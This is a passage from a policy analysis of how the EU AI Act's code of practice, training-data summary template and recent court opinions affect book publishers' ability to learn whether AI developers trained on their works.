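| Small companies | Some exemptions | More exemptions | Proportionality only | Proportionality only |
| Information on opt-outs | Publish | Publish | Help rightsholders obtain it | Publish, with notice of updates |
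| Complaints | Encouraged | Larger providers must handle them | Accept; no duty to act | Accept and act on them |

### The template for the training-data summary

On 24 July the Commission published the document that FEP had been waiting for since 2023. Unlike the code, the template is mandatory, and it also applies to open-source models. The level of detail in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) depends on where the provider got the data:

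- For free public datasets, it must name and link to each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type (text, images and so on) used in training. A general description is enough for the rest.
- For datasets licensed from rightsholders, it only states whether it has any and what type of content they cover.
- For other private datasets, it gives names only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise a general description.
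- For websites that it crawled, it names its crawlers, describes how they behaved and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
- For other sources, such as books that it scanned itself, it writes a short description.

The provider also gives the total amount of each type of data in very broad ranges. For text, the middle range is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

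Providers do not have to list individual works. A publisher that wants to know whether a particular novel was used to train a model has the best chance if the book was in a large public dataset, because the publisher can follow the link to the dataset and look for the title. Even then, the provider may have used only part of the dataset, and it only has to describe in general terms how it chose that part.

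The 3% threshold is also high for books. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset would count as large only above 300 billion tokens. A novel of 100,000 words has very roughly 130,000 tokens, so a dataset would need more than two million novels to count as large. A collection of several hundred thousand pirated books could stay below the threshold and be covered only by a general description.

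A publisher could seldom learn from the summary alone that a provider had used a given book. If a crawler took an extract from a bookseller's website, the summary might list the bookseller's domain, but not the page or the title. When a domain is not listed, the Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from it, but providers may refuse. If the book was in a private dataset unknown outside the company, the publisher learns almost nothing from the summary.

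The Commission says it left individual works out of the template because the Act asks for a "summary", which Recital 107 describes as comprehensive but not technically detailed. This is a sound reading of the law. The Commission adds in its *General FAQ* that the template lets rightsholders better assess what type of content a provider used and how far it respected the conditions for lawful mining. That is partly true. For example, a provider has to describe which opt-out formats it honoured and, where applicable, which ones the suppliers of its datasets honoured. This makes up for a little of what was lost when the experts deleted the code's measure on third-party data.

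The rule on private datasets is harder to defend. Recital 107 gives "large private or public databases" as examples of what a summary might list, yet the template requires providers to name private ones only when they are already known. The Commission cites trade secrets, which the recital also protects. But unless the summary names an unknown private collection, publishers can't discover that a provider used it.

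### The statement of 30 July

Six days after the template came out, all 39 organisations that had signed the March statement, including FEP, issued another one with an alliance of music managers. The European Writers' Council's *A betrayal of the EU AI Act’s objectives* (2025) reproduces the statement and lists the 40 signatories. The coalition objected to the code, the template and the Commission's guidelines for GPAI providers. It rejected the claims that the code struck "a fair and workable balance" and that the template would bring sufficient transparency, calling them "simply untrue" and "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives".

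The signatories called on the Commission to revisit the whole package and enforce Article 53 "in a meaningful way". They also asked the Parliament and the member states to challenge the process.

The signatories did not discuss any specific measure or mention robots.txt, piracy sites, third-party datasets or complaints, all of which the March statement had covered. They also proposed no changes to the template. They wrote that the Commission had "largely ignored" their feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the firmer duties on piracy sites, disclosure and complaints. Their criticism was better founded for the template, because publishers gained least on the summary. However, they again applied to both Article 53 duties an aim that Recital 107 gives only to the summary.

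The European Writers' Council had published a more detailed criticism a few days earlier, which FEP did not sign. Besides the gap on piracy, the Council criticised the deletion of the measure on third-party datasets and the lack of any "title-specific documentation" in the template. But it acknowledged that binding commitments had replaced "reasonable" and "best efforts", and it welcomed the measure on output. The joint statement would have been more convincing if it had also acknowledged these improvements.

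The writers also complained that AI companies had received the final draft before the member states. Several members of the European Parliament, including Benifei and McNamara, who hosted the May event, made a similar complaint in a letter reported by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that most providers had reportedly received the full text, while the Parliament was not consulted on significant late changes. Yet Benifei was much more positive about the final text than the coalition was, saying that he and his colleagues had secured important copyright protections in it.

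### The Commission, the technology industry and Bruegel

When the code came out, Virkkunen recommended it to providers with the words "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs", which is unlikely to have reassured publishers. On 1 August, two days after the joint statement, the Commission issued its formal opinion that the code "adequately covers" the duties in Article 53 and that signing it does not replace a provider's duties under copyright law, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The opinion settled whether companies could rely on the code under the AI Act, but not whether publishers could find out what those companies had copied.

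The technology industry found the code too strict. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), published on the same day as the code, Boniface de Champris said the copyright section "has worsened". He objected to the handling of complaints, "specific requirements for search engines" and vague processes for developing new opt-outs. His objection about search engines is weak, because the code only encourages signatories to ensure that opting out of AI training does not harm a site's indexing. His objection about opt-outs is stronger, because signatories promise to obey any format that passes the tests before anyone knows which formats will.

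CCIA and the writers largely objected to different things, so complaints from both sides don't prove that the code is balanced. CCIA attacked the measures that the experts had strengthened, while the writers concentrated on piracy sites, datasets and the template.

In September, Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) supported the publishers' diagnosis. It described a "subtle weakening of copyright enforcement" that had allowed most major AI developers to sign the code, with the exceptions of Meta and xAI. But its main evidence is the short list of domains, which belongs to the template and not to the code. The paper therefore supports the coalition's case against the template but offers little evidence about the copyright chapter.

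Bruegel also thought the weakening was sensible. Negotiating with millions of rightsholders would cost AI developers a great deal, and for many small web publishers the cost of a deal could exceed the licence fee. Bruegel argued that fully applying copyright law would endanger the EU's access to the best models. The argument about negotiation costs is less convincing for books than for small websites, because one publisher can often license many titles at once. Bruegel would prefer to let models learn from all "legally accessible content" and to regulate only what they produce. Publishers would then lose their opt-out, but a provider that trained on pirated books would still be breaking the law.

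## Opt-out protocols, enforcement and the courts, August 2025 to December 2026

The AI Act's duties for GPAI providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, three days after the coalition's last joint statement. By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, according to the European Commission's list, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets its copyright duties.

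### The start of enforcement

When the code came out, the Commission announced that signatories would have a year to put it fully into practice. The Börsenverein (2025), the German publishers' and booksellers' association, objected in its own statement that this grace period had no legal basis and diluted the Act's copyright rules. It had a point, because the Act sets the same starting date for signatories and everyone else. But the grace period made little practical difference, since under the Act the Commission couldn't fine GPAI providers until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

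Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. FEP had been complaining about the use of books since 2023, so much of the copying it had in mind was done to train these older models.

Even a large fine would be of limited help to publishers, because none of the money would go to them and they would still have to sue over the copying itself. The Commission would also judge a signatory's policy mainly by the code, so it might struggle to show that a company had broken a commitment by downloading a ready-made collection of pirated books.

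### Choosing the opt-out protocols

TDMRep, FEP's preferred opt-out format, depended on EU-level talks to qualify under Measure 1.3 of the code. The Commission prepared for these talks with a consultation on protocols that closed in January 2026. It held a workshop on 2 June and published a summary report within about a week, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, took part and called the report a step in a "continuing discussion", which suggests that the participants had not settled on a list of protocols.

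There was apparently still no agreement in the autumn. *Key Issues* (2026), which the open-licensing organisation Creative Commons drew up on 19 October for a different Commission consultation, includes the complaint that there is "no agreed standard" for opt-outs. If that is right, TDMRep's position had not changed since the code came out. Publishers could use it, and a court might well accept it as a machine-readable opt-out under the Copyright Directive, but signatories had made no firm promise to look for it. The firmer wording on opt-out formats, one of the coalition's main gains in the final text, would then have brought publishers almost nothing in fifteen months.

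Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EuGH-Gutachten* in early November that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a common robots.txt signal against AI training. This could spare site owners from blocking crawlers one by one, but it doesn't help with extracts on booksellers' websites. The signal may also give the three companies less reason to support another format.

Some of FEP's opponents also want standardised opt-outs. In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief for the Lisbon Council, Biga (2026) defends the EU's opt-out system as a fair compromise but argues that it needs clear criteria for when an opt-out is valid. A short list of accepted formats would benefit AI companies because they could ignore opt-outs in any other format. Such a list is more awkward for FEP, which would like TDMRep to become the standard, because the coalition had argued that the law lets rightsholders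 use whatever technology they choose. Any list would weaken that argument somewhat, and it would help establish TDMRep only if it included it.

### FEP turns to enforcement and new law

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a report on copyright and generative AI. It is a resolution, so it binds neither the Commission nor AI companies. According to ioplus' *Media vs Big Tech*, the Parliament rejected a single buyout payment for the use of journalism and called for immediate and proportionate compensation, with publishers free to set their own rates through voluntary licences.

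FEP responded the same day in a press release it issued alone, *Creative sectors need less good sentiments and more enforcement against generative AI*. It now criticised the AI Act itself, which it said had done little about the lack of transparency because of "insufficient transparency requirements and a lack of enforcement". The press release doesn't mention the code.

The complaint about the requirements dated back to 2023. The complaint about enforcement was premature with respect to the Commission, which could not impose fines for another five months. But copyright law was already in force, and FEP's president, Sonia Draga, asked both the Commission and the member states "to actually enforce the law" and to give publishers the tools to enforce their rights.

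The most important of these tools would be a presumption of use, which the Parliament had proposed and FEP supported. A publisher that sues normally has to prove that the provider copied its book, and publishers lacked the evidence to do this. Under the presumption, if the provider had not been transparent about its training data, a court would assume that it had used the book.

How much the presumption would help publishers depends on what counts as a failure to be transparent. A provider can correctly fill in the Commission's template for the training-data summary without naming any books. If a correct summary were enough to avoid the presumption, the presumption would apply only to providers that failed to complete one, and most publishers would be no better off. It would help them much more if the legislators also required a list of works, as FEP had wanted from the start.

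Biga lists a rebuttable presumption of use, alongside a duty to license every item, among the "major barriers" to data access that the opt-out system avoids. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a presumption wouldn't require a licence for works that the law already lets a company mine, and a company with good records could rebut it by searching its datasets for the title. It would, however, burden a developer that had kept poor records or bought data from others, and such a developer might face claims over books it had never used. Biga also argues that copyright still protects creators against what a trained model produces, so training isn't necessarily the best stage at which to protect them. But that protection does little for a publisher whose novel helped to train a model that never reproduces it.

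FEP more tentatively suggested two further measures. One was statutory damages against "mass copyright infringers", which would let publishers claim sums fixed by law without proving how much they had lost. The other was new obligations for online platforms that facilitate AI training or the sale of AI-generated output. FEP linked these obligations to a flood of "fake books", AI-generated titles not disclosed as such, on online booksellers' sites.

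FEP accepts that there is room for a market in AI licences but rejects mandatory licensing, under which AI companies could use a book for a fee and the publisher couldn't refuse. This fits its support for opt-outs, which would have little effect if publishers that had opted out still had to license. Without mandatory licensing, providers must negotiate with publishers or their representatives, which is the burden Bruegel had complained about.

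FEP was less careful in describing what AI companies had done. It accused them of "massive theft" and of completely disregarding European copyright law. It also wrote, without naming any cases, that American court cases had shown that developers regard books as their most important training data and chose to get them from illegal sources. The evidence that Meta trained on LibGen supports the claim about illegal sources for one large developer, but the accusation as a whole is too broad, because the TDM exception makes some unpaid copying legal.

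In early 2025, FEP and its allies had mostly asked for better wording, which the chairs could have supplied within weeks. A year later, apart from enforcement, FEP was asking for changes that only legislators could make. This shift was sensible because the experts had finished their work and no voluntary code could have shifted the burden of proof in a copyright case.

### Proving what a model was trained on

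Rightsholders had meanwhile begun to test the law in court. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich I ruled that OpenAI's models had unlawfully used song lyrics by nine German authors, according to Aera's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* (2026). GEMA, the collecting society that brought the case, had argued that the models had memorised and reproduced the lyrics. When a chatbot repeats a protected text, the rightsholder has evidence without needing the provider's list of sources, but there is no such evidence when a model has learned from a novel without repeating it.

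Like Company's case against Google shows the difficulty. The Hungarian company, which runs several news websites, claimed that Google had used its articles both to train Gemini and in the chatbot's answers. A Budapest court put four questions to the EU's Court of Justice, two of them about training. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the Advocates General who advise the Court, advised it to declare the two training questions inadmissible (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). One of his reasons was that there was no evidence that Google had used the articles in training.

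Like Company produced only one example, a Gemini summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the summary included pool measurements that the article never mentioned. A court can infer very little about the contents of the training data from such an answer.

Szpunar's other reason applies only to press publishers. Like Company relied on a special right that EU law gives them over the online use of their publications, and he considers that training a model is not an online use. Book publishers rely on ordinary copyright, so this reasoning doesn't affect them. His views on the chatbot's answers mostly don't affect them either. He thinks those answers can infringe the press publishers' right if Gemini gets around a paywall or copies an article's wording so closely that nobody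 needs to read the original.

### Szpunar on the exception for text and data mining

Szpunar nevertheless went on to discuss training in general. In his view, training involves copying protected works, but the TDM exception generally allows it. He found that this result is unchanged by the three-step test, which limits exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightsholder. His view is a clear setback for anyone who thinks that training a commercial model on books always requires permission. It also weakens FEP's claim of "massive theft", since training without a licence would be illegal only where a company had failed to meet the exception's conditions.

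The opinion gives the coalition more support on those conditions. As Cornelißen summarises it, companies that train models may not use obviously illegal sources, such as piracy sites and shadow libraries (large unauthorised collections of books and articles), or circumvent technical protection. The code's commitment on piracy is narrower, because it covers only sites officially recognised as pirate sites. If the Court agreed with Szpunar, it would confirm the coalition's view that the law on lawful access is stricter than the code.

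The opinion is more mixed on opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a common way to opt out, along with Google-Extended, a name that site owners can block in robots.txt to keep their pages out of Google's AI training. This weakens the coalition's request to leave robots.txt out of the code. But he thinks a reservation in a website's terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it, which supports the coalition's argument that robots.txt is only one possible tool. That condition could also favour TDMRep, because a machine can read its value more easily than a page of legal terms.

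Szpunar refers rightsholders to the AI Act's training-data summary to check whether companies respect opt-outs. For book publishers, this is the weakest part of his answer, because the summary seldom shows whether a particular book was used. At most, a publisher that has opted out on its own website may find its domain listed there and have grounds to ask questions.

Szpunar also considers whether EU copyright law can protect works against training outside the EU. The coalition had wanted the code to cover training anywhere, in line with Recital 106 of the AI Act, but the Act and copyright law are separate. If EU copyright law did not apply to training in the United States, for example, a provider that ignored an opt-out there might breach the AI Act, and the Commission could fine it, but the publisher would have no claim under EU copyright law for the copying.

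None of this binds the Court. The judges have begun their deliberations, and if they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they can decide the case without ruling on training. Szpunar also warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel argues in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026) that the opinion depends on publishers being able to bargain with companies like Google, which no competition authority has found to be the case. The objection is strongest for news websites that need Google to send them readers. Book publishers can usually withhold a whole ebook from anyone who hasn't paid, but that gives them little bargaining power if a developer can get the same book from a shadow library without anyone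 finding out.

### Frankfurt and the copyright review

At the Frankfurt Book Fair on 7 October 2026, two months after the Commission's power to fine was due to begin, a panel on trust in science concluded that the AI Act gives publishers useful tools but that weak enforcement limits their value. FEP had no speaker on the panel. The sharpest criticism came from Elizabeth Crossick, head of EU government affairs at the information and publishing group RELX, who called many of the Act's requirements "very weak" and said that without consequences AI companies had little incentive to comply (Dupuy, 2026, in *Frankfurter Buchmesse 2026*).

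The Act provides for penalties, so the complaint is fair only as a description of practice. Dupuy's account mentions no fine against any provider, though two months would have been very little time to investigate one. Crossick also argued that litigation comes too late, after companies have taken the content, and called for stricter rules in advance and liability provisions. Todd Carpenter, who heads the American standards organisation NISO, preferred flexible rules and expected business customers to push developers towards systems that cite their sources. Such customers may well want to know where an answer comes from, but they have less reason to care which novels a company used to train its models.

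The day before, publishers had issued the Frankfurt Appeal, which asks policymakers to make existing rules effective before adding new ones. This was more cautious than FEP's position in March, although a presumption of use could be presented as a way to make existing copyright enforceable.

A presumption of use and statutory damages would both need new legislation. The place to argue for it was the Commission's review of EU copyright rules, which could lead to such legislation. The Commission launched the review in May 2026 to deal with generative AI and fair pay for creators, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 25 May 2026* (2026), and held a targeted consultation from September to November.

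Creative Commons proposed in the consultation a common opt-out standard, an EU registry of opt-outs, and best practices for filling in the training-data summary. A registry could suit book publishers better than robots.txt does. If it recorded opt-outs by title, a publisher could reserve its rights in a novel once, and the reservation would cover extracts wherever they appeared online. Providers would still have to match the texts in their datasets to the titles in the registry.
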